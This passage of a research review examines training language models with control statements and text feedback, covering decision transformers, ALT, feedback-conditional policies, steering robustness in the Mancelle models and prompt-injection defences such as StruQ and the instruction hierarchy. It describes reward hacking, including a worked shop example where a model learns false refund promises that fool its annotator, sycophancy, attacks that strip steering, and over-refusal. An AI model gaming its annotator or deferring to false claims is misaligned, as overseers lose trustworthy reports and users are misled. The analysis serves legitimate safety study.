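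Replacing one return-to-go token has a different effect from replacing all of them, which also suggests a problem with the design. Neighbouring returns-to-go cover many of the same future rewards, so a single changed token contradicts the others. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) removes this conflict by giving the model only the current return-to-go, and reports that the earlier ones are unnecessary in theory and worsen performance in practice.

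### Text adventures and household robots

Decision transformers can also act through language. In *Long-Context Language Decision Transformers and Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments*, Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained language model on records of five text adventure games, in which the player types commands, for example to open a door. Each game came with one complete solution, and the researchers made about 1,000 records per game by following it part of the way and then taking 100 random steps.

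The maximum score varies from game to game, and a new player wouldn't know it. So the model predicts the target itself, and the software picks the target g that maximises

P(g | the game so far) · exp(α · g)

With α at zero, the formula selects the most likely score, which is poor because most of the records are poor. A higher α favours high scores that still have some chance of occurring. With α at 10 or 20, the model played about as well as when it received the true maximum score. In the two-button example, the formula would favour the gamble if α were high enough, because it would select the highest score that sometimes occurs.

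Gontier and colleagues compared four numbers that could serve as the target. The scores are percentages of the maximum, averaged over the five games.

| Target | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Return-to-go | 26.7 |
| Average reward per remaining step | 33.7 |
| Reward for the next action | 36.4 |
| Final score of the whole game | 36.6 |

Return-to-go came last, almost entirely because of one game, *Enchanter*, where it earned 45 points out of 400, compared with 235 for the reward for the next action. On the other four games, the averages were close together. Training the model to predict the game's next message as well as its own action improved results on every game and raised the average over all four targets from 24.7 to 33.3 per cent. The models played the same games they had trained on, so the results are weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar ones.

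Some recent robots are trained with an advantage instead of a score. An advantage is how much better an action turned out than expected in that situation. Gao, Wu and colleagues proposed this in *ACT* to make decision transformers less sensitive to luck. The company Physical Intelligence (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used advantages to train a model that controls robots from camera images and instructions. The robots attempt a task, people sometimes step in to correct them, and the model then trains on the attempts and corrections with advantages as labels. The robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The corrections and extra practice contributed too, so these figures don't measure the effect of the labels alone.

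One practical advantage of this approach, according to *Physical AI* (2026), is that engineers can collect a batch of attempts, update the model away from the robot and test the new version before using it, instead of changing the model after every action.

An advantage removes the effect of luck only if it is based on an action's average result. In the file of 1,000 button presses, the average payout is 4.5. If we score each press by its own result, a winning gamble has an advantage of +5.5 and a safe play has only +3.5, so a model asked for the highest advantage would still gamble. If a value estimate first averages all the gambles, their advantage falls to −3.5 and the safe button has the higher advantage.

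### From scores to sentences

None of these experiments compared sentences that describe an act with sentences that describe its result, so any conclusion about text is an inference. The condition proved by Paster and colleagues suggests checking whether a control statement still depends on anything else once the reply is fixed. "The answer cites a source for each claim" depends only on what the model writes, while "The user was delighted" also depends on the user's mood and on what happened after the reply was sent.

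The shop can run into the two-button problem. Suppose its staff answered 500 complaints by promising that the parcel would come the next day, which was true one time in ten. They answered another 500 by giving a realistic date and refunding the delivery charge. The promise delighted 50 customers and infuriated 450. The second kind of reply satisfied everyone but delighted only 10. Of the 60 replies labelled "The customer was delighted", 50 made the rash promise. A model given this label would make that promise 83 per cent of the time, and nine in ten of those promises would be false. If the label were instead "gives a realistic date and refunds the delivery charge", the model would write the better reply every time.

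Many labels fall between these extremes. A program computed the toxicity scores behind Korbak and colleagues' "good" and "bad" tags from the text alone, so luck did not affect them. A customer's rating of 5 out of 5 may reflect a fast courier as much as a good reply. A reader's comment used as a control statement can mix both kinds of information in one sentence. Even the statement about citations becomes less certain if we add that the sources support the claims, because the model may lack information about what the sources contain.

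The same fixes should work here too. An annotator could describe how customers usually respond to a certain kind of reply, rather than how one customer happened to respond, just as ESPER labels a game with its group's average. The shop could also label replies with the actions that tend to please customers instead of the customers' reactions. It would then have to know which actions those are, whereas with a score or a happy comment, the model has to find them.

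Neither change would remove the need for training examples of the requested behavior. If a shop's staff never cited a source, its data contains no replies that do, and a clearer label can't make up for that. Sentences may have an advantage over numbers here, because a model trained on general English text has already been trained on examples of people citing sources, while a return of 12 has no meaning outside its own game. But the shop's training data still wouldn't guarantee the result, just as the decision transformer's data didn't guarantee its high scores on Seaquest.

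## Can a written critique take the place of a reward?

In most experiments with written critiques, the annotator, usually a language model, reads only the output, so luck doesn't affect the label. Training on such critiques has matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and general reasoning. There is much less evidence that this training makes a model less likely to exploit its annotator's mistakes. Most newer methods use critiques alongside a reward.

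### From tokens to words

Quark (2022) sorts a model's outputs by reward into groups of equal size and marks each group with its own new token. The user then prompts the model with the best group's token. Chain of Hindsight (2023) uses cues in plain English, such as "good" and "bad". SteerLM (2023) uses numerical scores for several qualities at once, in labels such as "harmful:0,helpful:2".

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) built on all three. Its method, ALT, adapts the decision transformer by replacing the target score with a phrase. The model writes several outputs for each prompt, an annotator gives each output a phrase, and the model trains on the outputs with their phrases in front. In the next round, the model writes with the best phrase in front, the annotator labels the new outputs, and the model trains again.

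A test on toxic language used Perspective API, a Google service that scores toxicity, as the annotator. ALT turned the scores into five phrases ranging from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". The model, GPT-2 large, wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and the researchers took the worst score for each prompt and averaged these across prompts. The average was 0.527 before training, 0.148 after training with Quark and 0.082 after training with ALT.

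Abadal Lloret and colleagues also report that ALT produced 62 per cent less toxicity than PPO, then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. But they took PPO's score of 0.218 from earlier work that used an older version of Perspective API. Quark's score fell from 0.196 to 0.148 when they rescored it with the newer version. If PPO's score had fallen by the same proportion, ALT's advantage would be about 50 per cent.

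ALT also trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model scored the summaries, and ALT turned each score into one of five words, from "Excellent" to "Horrible". In another version, GPT-3.5 wrote free-form comments instead.

| Method | Reward-model score | GPT-4 preferred it to PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 2.89 | |
| PPO | 3.38 | |
| Quark | 3.52 | 36% |
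| ALT, five preset words | 3.58 | 50% |
| ALT, free comments | 2.82 | 33% |

With preset words as feedback, ALT matched PPO while writing summaries about a third shorter. ALT used 19,000 prompts to PPO's 116,000, but it wrote 96 summaries for each prompt, so it didn't necessarily use less compute.

Quark and ALT received the same information about each summary, namely which fifth of the scores it fell into, so ALT's advantage can't come from more detailed feedback. It probably comes from the model already knowing what "Excellent" means, whereas it has to learn what Quark's new tokens mean.

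A test on dialogue suggests the same. GPT-3.5 sorted replies into four categories, such as "Harmless and very helpful", and the researchers gave one model these verdicts as phrases and another the same verdicts as SteerLM-style numbers. The model given phrases produced 49 per cent more "Harmless and very helpful" replies and half as many harmful ones. The model given numbers became less harmful partly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer.

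The free-form comments produced no improvement over the starting model, even though they should have carried the most information. Abadal Lloret and colleagues suspect that the annotator, GPT-3.5, was the cause, because it sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary.

### The feedback-conditional policy

In 2025, Luo and colleagues got better results from free-form comments, with GPT-5-nano as the annotator. They call their 7-billion-parameter language model a feedback-conditional policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

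Training starts offline, on a fixed set of answers. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and the researchers drop any problem where all eight are right or all are wrong. From each remaining problem, they take one right and one wrong answer. GPT-5-nano then writes a comment on each, such as "correct but verbose". The comment goes in front of the problem, between two new markers that identify it as the expected feedback, and the model learns to predict the answer. Good, bad and mixed comments all stay in the data.

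The online rounds then apply the same hindsight labelling to the model's latest attempts. For each problem, the software picks a positive comment from the earlier data and the model writes four answers to fit it. GPT-5-nano reads these answers and writes new comments, which replace the positive one in the training data. If the model was asked for a correct answer and wrote a wrong one, it trains on that answer with a comment that the answer is wrong.

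Luo and colleagues compared their method with two that use scores or verdicts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on the correct answers. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, writes several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GPT-5-nano supplied both the comments and GRPO's scores. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

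| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Comments, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Comments, offline then online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Comments therefore did about as well as scores from the same annotator. The lead of 0.3 points in mathematics means little because GRPO was ahead on some of the five benchmarks and behind on others. The result also depended on taking four training steps in each online round; with smaller rounds and a single step, accuracy was 35.3 per cent.

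Luo and colleagues describe their method as working without verifiers or data filtering, but their experiment used some of both. The annotator saw the reference answer to each problem, and the researchers chose the offline data by correctness. We don't know how well the method would work on problems without reference answers, where written comments would be most useful.

The quality of the comments mattered less than one might expect. GPT-5-nano also wrote comments in the style of an ordinary user, such as "I am confused. There seems to be a mistake in your solution." Training on these gave a score of 32.8 per cent in mathematics, only 2.5 points lower than training on professional-style comments under the same conditions.

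### What the model does with a bad review

As the earlier figures showed, the model did far worse at mathematics when the researchers gave it a negative comment asking for incoherent, unfocused work, and its answers were more than twice as long. An ordinary assistant built from the same base model scored about 77 per cent whether the researchers told it to expect praise or criticism. It evidently ignored the comments, so the control over the first model comes from its training.

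The model followed requests about style more closely than requests for correctness. When the comment described a correct answer with "superfluous code", the share of answers containing code rose from 22.7% to 74.3%, but only 53.9% of the answers were right.

In theory, the positive comment should have given much higher accuracy than 68.5 per cent. Luo and colleagues prove that if the annotator praises every right answer and no wrong ones, a perfectly trained model asked for praise will always be right. But the annotator had the reference answer when it wrote "correct", and the model has to produce a right answer without it.

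### Does a critique keep what a score loses?

Luo and colleagues' results are a poor test of their claim that a score throws away information. The benchmarks only check whether the final answer is right, which a score can fully express. Luo and colleagues also instructed GPT-5-nano to describe each answer in general terms and not to mention where the answer went wrong. Its comments were therefore closer to a few scores put into words than to detailed criticism.

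Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. An 8-billion-parameter model attempted a problem, a much larger model criticised the attempt, and the small model tried again. Training then taught the small model to write the improved answer without the critique. On puzzles about who is lying, this method scored 80.2 per cent, compared with 37.3 per cent for GRPO. The gain on competition mathematics was much smaller, from 52.6 to 54.8 per cent. When they cut each critique to a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, the results were clearly worse. The details therefore helped, although some of the gain may simply come from transferring the large model's knowledge to the small one.

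Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, trained a model without using a larger one. The model writes a program, the software runs it, and the same model then rereads its program alongside the error messages and, if one exists, a successful attempt of its own. Training makes a token less likely if the model finds it less plausible after seeing this feedback. On programming-contest problems, the method reached 48.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO. Part of the gain came from judging each token separately. But the method still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged the judgements into one number per program, so the feedback also helped.

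Tayal and colleagues, in their September 2026 survey, describe feedback-conditioned training as learning from a problem, a critique of a first attempt and a revised answer. A critique used this way differs from a control statement because it describes the earlier attempt rather than the output that follows. They put ALT and the feedback-conditional policy in this category, but both methods place the comment before the output it describes.

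The details that make a critique better than a score are often the least useful in a control statement. "Line 73 divides by zero" is very useful to a model about to fix line 73. As a control statement, it trains the model to write programs that divide by zero on line 73, which nobody will ask for. In conditional training, the model can learn from such a comment only indirectly, by combining it with what other comments show about good programs.

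This may be one reason many newer methods use critiques to find better answers and a reward to decide which ones to learn from. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes several recent methods that combine the two. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge supplies both a reward and a comment, and the model learns to do without the comment at run time. *MulFeRL* (2026) argues that feedback shouldn't be optimised directly, and counts a critique as useful only if a verifier confirms that the next attempt improved. *LANPO* (2025) reports that simpler attempts to add language feedback to reinforcement learning failed because either the feedback leaked the answer or the model's behaviour collapsed.

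### Pleasing the annotator

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task it was supposed to measure. Luo and colleagues argue that their method carries less risk of this because it doesn't optimise a score. In their training chart, GPT-5-nano's scores for their model and the GRPO model both rose quickly at first. The GRPO model's scores later rose above their model's, even though the two were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues conclude from this that their model avoided reward hacking.

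This is weak evidence. The GRPO model's extra points didn't come with lower accuracy, and they could reflect clearer explanations as easily as tricks. The paper doesn't show any answers in which the GRPO model fooled the annotator.

Two other results suggest that conditional training can go wrong in a similar way. In ALT's toxicity test, a KL penalty was important because without it the model could get low toxicity scores by writing gibberish. When Luo and colleagues let the model request concise answers, its answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. They suspect a loop in which short answers were praised for being concise, and training on them made the next answers even shorter. They fixed the problem by removing comments about length from the requests.

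The posterior formula shows how such a loop works. Offline training multiplies the reference distribution by p(c | x, o) once, and each online round multiplies the result by the same factor again. If the model learns perfectly and always requests the same comment c, then after n online rounds

P(o | x, c) is proportional to π(o | x) · p(c | x, o)^(n+1)

After n online rounds, conditional training has the same solution as reward maximisation with a KL coefficient β of 1/(n+1). Ten rounds lower β from 1 to about 0.09, so each round moves conditional training closer to the reinforcement learning it was meant to replace.

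Suppose the shop's model can also write a fourth reply, which promises a full refund that the shop will never pay. The model writes it only once in 1,000 replies, but the annotator, who can't see the shop's accounts, always calls it helpful. The table shows what happens if the shop keeps asking for "helpful" replies.

| Reply | Chance of being called helpful | Offline only | 5 online rounds | 10 online rounds | 30 online rounds |
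| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curt | 10% | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Warm | 50% | 31% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Real refund of the delivery charge | 90% | 6% | 69% | 75% | 28% |
| False promise of a full refund | 100% | 1% | 13% | 24% | 72% |

For the first ten rounds, training mostly does what the shop wants, as curt replies disappear and real refunds become common. By round 30, most replies are false promises. The annotator's approval rate rises throughout, from 28 per cent after offline training to 97 per cent, so the shop can't use it to detect the problem.

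Relabelling doesn't prevent this, because it corrects the model only when an answer fails to earn the requested comment, and the false promise earns it every time. Real training won't follow the formula exactly, because models learn imperfectly and Luo and colleagues used many different positive comments. Stopping after a few rounds would help, and so would adding comments from an annotator that can see the accounts.

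The formula also suggests which mistakes to look for. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained models with GRPO against language-model judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a single bracket. The first flaw a model exploited was consistently the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model wrote that kind of answer and how often the judge accepted it. The same product determines an output's share after offline conditional training, although nobody has repeated the experiment with that method.

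Models can also game written feedback. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for writing critiques that matched those of human reviewers. When the reward counted how many of the human points the model covered, it learned to write far too many critiques. After the researchers changed the measure, it learned to repeat the same ones. A better judge can help. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge began writing long, repetitive and overly agreeable replies, but these tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge.

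*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* provides the best support here for using language as feedback. It trained a reward model to produce text instead of a score and reports fewer needless refusals. But the method still uses reinforcement learning, so it supports making feedback richer, not removing the reward.

### When the critique is wrong

Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained to follow critiques may also follow incorrect ones. They cite work by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), that work studied ordinary assistants and linked sycophancy to training on human preferences. Sharma and colleagues didn't measure how ALT or the feedback-conditional policy responds to a false comment.

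Still, there is good reason to expect a model trained this way to go along with comments that assume something false. In conditional training, the comment is supposed to be true of the answer that follows, so the model practices making its answers fit comments but never practices rejecting them. If a user requests an answer that "correctly concludes that the parcel arrived on Tuesday", the easiest way to comply is to write that it arrived on Tuesday, even if it didn't.

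Models also start with a tendency to defer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 models at different stages of training. Every base model (one that had only been pretrained) shifted its answers towards claims in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model with further training. The first tendency is more relevant here because a control statement is part of the prompt. Better reasoning offers only limited protection. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of every model, including some of the strongest.

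The annotator can add to the problem if it rates agreement highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward outputs. The same condition applies to conditional training, because a request for praise selects from the outputs that received praise. If customers praise replies that accept their version of events, a shop that prompts its model with "the customer was pleased" will get more replies that accept the customer's version, whether or not it is true.

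## Does the control hold when the surrounding text pulls the other way?

Other text in a prompt can weaken the effect of a control statement. Suppose the shop asks its model for a warm reply, but the customer's message quotes ten curt emails, or ends by demanding a one-line answer with no pleasantries. Either could make the reply curt. To prevent this, Castillo and colleagues built their Mancelle models to receive the description through a separate channel. Opposing instructions affect these models much less than they affect prompted models, but the Mancelle models score lower on benchmarks, and the tests mostly covered topics and styles rather than conduct.

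### How other text overrides a statement

Let f be the kind of text the model is writing, such as warm or curt. If nothing fixes f, the model's prediction averages over the possibilities:

p(next token | context) = sum over f of p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

The last factor is the model's guess about f, which a few Reddit-like sentences could change in the earlier example of Wikipedia and Reddit.

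In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) describe how the guess changes. They model the odds of one kind of text against another as the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the context. Suppose the shop's statement makes a warm reply 50 times as likely as a curt one, and each curt email in the context halves those odds. The chance of a warm reply is 98 per cent with no curt emails, 86 per cent after three, 44 per cent after six and 9 per cent after nine. The chance falls much more over the second three emails than over the first three.

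Bigelow and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B when they filled its context with answers typical of a psychopath or a narcissist. Each further example had less effect than in my simplified arithmetic, but the model still switched suddenly. Activation steering moved the switching point by changing the starting odds. In conditions not used to fit the formula, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

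A statement can also lose influence simply because a lot of text follows it. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), chatbots can drift noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One suspected cause is that the model attends less to the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) measured this attention in one part of LLaMA2-7B and found that it fell sharply with each new turn.

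*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how a prompt's effect fades inside the model. The study gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal states as the text went on. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. With an exponent of −0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter each time the text grows tenfold. The difference shrank more slowly in untrained models.

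In ordinary use, a statement influences the output partly through the text the model has already written, because a warm opening makes a warm ending more likely. Xiang removed this effect by using the same text after both prompts. Xiang also tried boosting the model's attention to the prompt, and the model followed its instructions better but began to echo them in its replies.

### How the Mancelle models work

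The larger model, Mancelle-3B, has 3 billion parameters. Its control statements list features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds another model's activations using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Many of the features respond to something recognisable, such as loans and mortgages.

Castillo and colleagues cut educational web pages into segments of about 256 tokens. They ran each segment separately through Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, and recorded how strongly each of 65,536 features responded. Many of these features were redundant or meaningless. They selected 16,261 good ones with help from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then merged similar features and chose the groups that best covered the data. This left 844 units, each with a description in plain English.

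For each segment, the software lists 1 to 48 units as present and up to 48 as absent. It varies these numbers at random so that the model doesn't learn to depend on a list of a certain length. The present units are the ones that responded most strongly relative to their usual response.

A second network, the encoder, reads the list. The main network can look up the encoder's output while it predicts text, but the text doesn't affect the encoder. Each segment of text has its own list, which affects only that segment. A user who wants the same topic throughout includes it in every list, so the statement is never thousands of tokens back.

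Putting the list in a separate channel doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it when the surrounding text suggests something else. Even with Korbak and colleagues' "good" tag, for example, a row of email addresses led to more addresses. Mancelle's training therefore includes examples in which the list and the context conflict, created by splicing at 15 per cent of segment boundaries. An article about volcanoes might suddenly turn to mortgages, with the change indicated only in the list. At these points, the list of absent units contains the features that the original continuation had and the new one lacks, such as lava.

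The model also needs a list when the user doesn't want to steer, so it learns to predict the next segment's features from the text so far and normally writes from those predictions. To steer, the software mixes the predictions with the features the user wants. At full strength, the user's features replace the predictions completely.

The user can choose features in two ways. The first compares examples that contain a concept with examples that don't, using 144 examples per concept. The second starts from one sentence, which a program compares with the descriptions of the units. A small network then corrects the result. On new concepts, this correction raised the similarity to the example-derived features from 0.03 to 0.41.

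After pretraining, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations and on 361,018 steered ones. In the steered conversations, GPT-4.1-mini answered a question while working in an unrelated concept that it was not allowed to name. Another check removed the roughly 12 per cent of replies in which the concept had changed a correct answer.

### Steering without opposition

Castillo and colleagues tested 100 concepts, each with ten unrelated questions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored every reply from 0 to 2 on how much it reflected the concept, whether it addressed the question and how fluent it was. Without steering, Mancelle's replies scored about 0.27 for reflecting the concept.

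The main comparison model was Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size, which Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same ordinary conversations. They then made two more versions by training it on the steered conversations, with the concept written in the prompt. One version used an instruction in plain English, and the other used a list of features with levels, in the style of SteerLM. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B are stronger models, each pretrained on more than 10 trillion tokens, compared with about 500 billion for Mancelle-3B.

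| Model and method | Concept | Addresses the question | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mancelle-3B, features from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, features from a sentence | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, prompt only | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned with instructions | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned with feature lists | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt only | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
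| SmolLM3-3B, prompt only | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

When the surrounding text did not oppose the steering, the fine-tuned model with ordinary instructions did best, and it was also more fluent than Mancelle. Castillo and colleagues note that the comparison favours this model because its instructions had the same form in training and testing, but a developer could also keep the form the same. The table therefore gives little reason to build a separate channel if nobody is working against the steering.

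Activation steering did much worse. On Pythia, adding a vector for the concept could raise the concept score to 1.11, but by then fluency had fallen to 0.03.

Mancelle's effect also grows unevenly with its strength setting. When the features came from examples, the concept score was 0.37 at half strength, 0.57 at two-thirds and 1.31 at full strength. Most of the effect therefore comes when the user's features have almost entirely replaced the model's own predictions.

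The scores are rough. Three people also rated 150 replies, and their concept scores were identical to the judge's 60 per cent of the time and to one another's 54 per cent of the time. The judge therefore agreed with them about as often as another person would have.

### Opposing instructions

Castillo and colleagues then tried three attacks that added text to each question, aiming to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent. In the first, a language model proposed up to eight opposing instructions for each concept, and the software kept those that worked. In the second, they trained a small model to write the added text. The third used a soft prompt, a few vectors that take the place of words but need not correspond to real ones. An attacker can optimise these vectors directly but needs access to the model's internals.

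The table shows average concept scores for 50 of the concepts. The percentages show how much of the original score remained after the first attack. Each attack had its own unattacked run, and the starting scores differed slightly between these runs.

| Model and method | No attack | Proposed instructions | Trained attacker | Soft prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mancelle-3B, examples | 1.33 | 1.23 (92%) | 1.33 | 1.06 |
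| Mancelle-3B, sentence | 1.16 | 1.02 (88%) | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned with instructions | 1.66 | 1.41 (85%) | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned with feature lists | 1.26 | 0.92 (73%) | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt only | 1.24 | 0.32 (26%) | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt only | 1.22 | 0.24 (19%) | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The two prompted models lost nearly all their steering in the first attack, since even unsteered replies score almost 0.3. A single proposed instruction cut their scores by half or more, and their replies became more fluent as the concept disappeared.

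In the first attack, the fine-tuned model with ordinary instructions kept a smaller share of its score than Mancelle did but still scored higher, at 1.41 against 1.23. Mancelle did better only under the stronger attacks. The trained attacker removed 21 of the 47 concepts that the fine-tuned model had clearly expressed, but only 2 of Mancelle's 37.

The first two attacks exaggerate the difference between Mancelle and the prompted models. The prompted models received both the steering instruction and the opposing one in the user's message, with the opposing one last. Most users would want a model to obey the later instruction. A weak model may also resist an opposing instruction because it is bad at following instructions in general. Castillo and colleagues suggest this to explain why all their smaller models resisted one version of the first attack about equally well.

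The soft prompts are better evidence because they don't depend on the model understanding an instruction. With these prompts, Mancelle kept 81 per cent of its concept score, while the two fine-tuned models kept 33 and 36 per cent.

### A closer comparison

Mancelle-3B and Pythia differ in training data and design, so Castillo and colleagues also trained a smaller pair. Mancelle-400M has 412 million parameters. The control model has 399 million parameters and no encoder, and was trained on the same data.

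Mancelle-400M scored 1.51 for the concept and 0.85 for fluency. Prompting the control model gave 0.76 and 0.89, and fine-tuning it separately for each concept gave 0.93 and 0.98. A steering vector gave 1.43 for the concept but almost no fluency. After the attacks on the input, Mancelle still scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for the concept, while the control model scored at most 0.83. But the control model kept a similar share of its score, so this experiment mainly shows that Mancelle steers more strongly to begin with.

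It is also unclear which part of the design matters. The control model was pretrained without labels, and the Pythia models were fine-tuned on labels as ordinary text only after pretraining. None of the comparison models was pretrained with the labels as ordinary text, as Korbak and colleagues' models were with their tags. Comparison with such a model would show whether the separate channel adds any benefit beyond that of labelling the data during pretraining.

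### What the channel costs

Mancelle-3B averaged 0.317 across six benchmarks, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.338 for Pythia and 0.431 for Qwen2.5-3B. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to training Mancelle on the same data nearly ten times.

Repetition can't easily explain the results for the smaller pair, which trained on the same data. Mancelle-400M scored 0.154 and the control model scored 0.221. Another control model, with the same main network as Mancelle but no encoder, scored 0.213, so adding the channel seems to have hurt performance on these tasks. The drop may be smaller in the current design, since Mancelle-400M used an earlier list of 2,074 units.

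Labelling also takes a lot of compute. It took only 5 to 10 per cent of the compute budget for Mancelle-3B because training used each label nearly ten times. For a dataset of the same size without repetition, Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling would take about half as much compute as pretraining. This ratio should fall for larger models if the same annotator is good enough for them, because only the training compute per token grows with model size. For a model ten times as large, it would be around 5 per cent.

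### Attacks on the internals

The channel protects against text, but someone who can change the model's activations can still weaken the steering. Castillo and colleagues subtracted a vector for the concept as the model wrote, and could cut Mancelle's concept score by up to 39 per cent while keeping at least 80 per cent of its fluency. The same attack cut the score by only 11 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B and 16 per cent for SmolLM3-3B when they were steered by prompts.

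Soft prompts also worked on Mancelle, lowering the concept score from 1.33 to 0.38, when the attacker could control some extra vectors that each token feeds into 14 layers. These vectors lay far outside the range of real tokens. When Castillo and colleagues took a more restricted attack and replaced its optimised tokens with the nearest real ones, the steering remained almost as strong. A person who can only type is therefore unlikely to achieve the same effect.

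Text can still affect the channel in one indirect way, through the features the model predicts from what it has read. Castillo and colleagues ran their attacks with steering at full strength, where the user's features replace those predictions. At lower strengths, misleading text could change the predictions, and the experiments don't show how well the steering would hold.

### Topics, not conduct

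Most of the concepts were subjects or kinds of wording, such as rental services, ecology and database operations. When Castillo and colleagues asked Mancelle why Kobe beef is so expensive and steered it towards loans and mortgages, it wrote about "high liquidity premiums" and compared the beef to a blue-chip stock. In another version, it compared the price to a corporate loan and wrote that Kobe beef usually comes from Argentina, when it actually comes from Japan. A factually wrong reply like this can still score well for the concept.

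The tests therefore don't show whether a user could make the model honest, or stop it from promising refunds that the shop won't pay. The 844 units may not include suitable features. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, another model with concepts built in during training, has about 33,000 labelled concepts, but a longer list helps only if the annotator can recognise the behaviour in the text.

Sentences that say what to avoid are a particular problem. When Castillo and colleagues described the absence of a concept in plain English, the program picked features related to the concept and steered the model towards it. Reversing the features for the concept itself worked much better. To avoid curt replies, the shop would have to find the features for curtness and mark them as absent, instead of writing "not curt".

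### Marking where text comes from

Developers can also leave the control statement in the prompt and train the model to give it priority over other text. They can then write any rule in plain English, including rules about conduct.

This training is mainly meant to prevent prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in a document it should only read. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares the attack to an early payphone trick. The telephone network sent commands as tones on the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller with the right toy whistle could make free calls. Engineers fixed this by giving commands a separate channel.

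StruQ puts reserved markers around the developer's instructions and the data, and removes those markers from anything a user submits. The model trains on examples where the data contains extra instructions that it must ignore. This reduced the success rate of hand-written attacks to below 2 per cent. Against one automatically optimised attack, the rate fell only from 97 to 58 per cent on Llama, so Chen and colleagues don't consider the system fully secure.

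Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, sort instructions into several ranks by source, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above those in web pages and other tool outputs. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the higher ones. For example, if a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, it should speak Spanish when a customer asks, but not give gardening advice. After they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave this way, it became much better at protecting its system prompt. It also resisted jailbreaks better, even though its new training data contained none, but it sometimes refused harmless requests.

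In both methods, a word starts with the same internal representation whether it is part of an instruction or part of the data, and the model has to work out which from the surrounding text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes this by applying a fixed rotation to the vector of every data token. On a test of how well models keep instructions and data apart, the rotation raised scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over models that used only markers and a written explanation. On one set of injection attacks, it cut the average success rate from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent. The attack tests covered only single exchanges, so they don't measure drift over a long conversation.

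*System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (Li, 2026) describes the method most similar to Mancelle's channel. It adds cross-attention layers to a pretrained model to give it a direct route from the system prompt, so no pretraining set has to be labelled, and the statement can be any text. The effects on instruction-following and security varied by task, and the added layers generally worked better late in the network than early.

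Castillo and colleagues didn't compare Mancelle with any of these methods. The most useful test would use a model trained to prioritize instructions by their source, with the steering instruction in the system prompt and the opposing instruction in the user's message.

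## Does a model keep to a statement it wrote itself?

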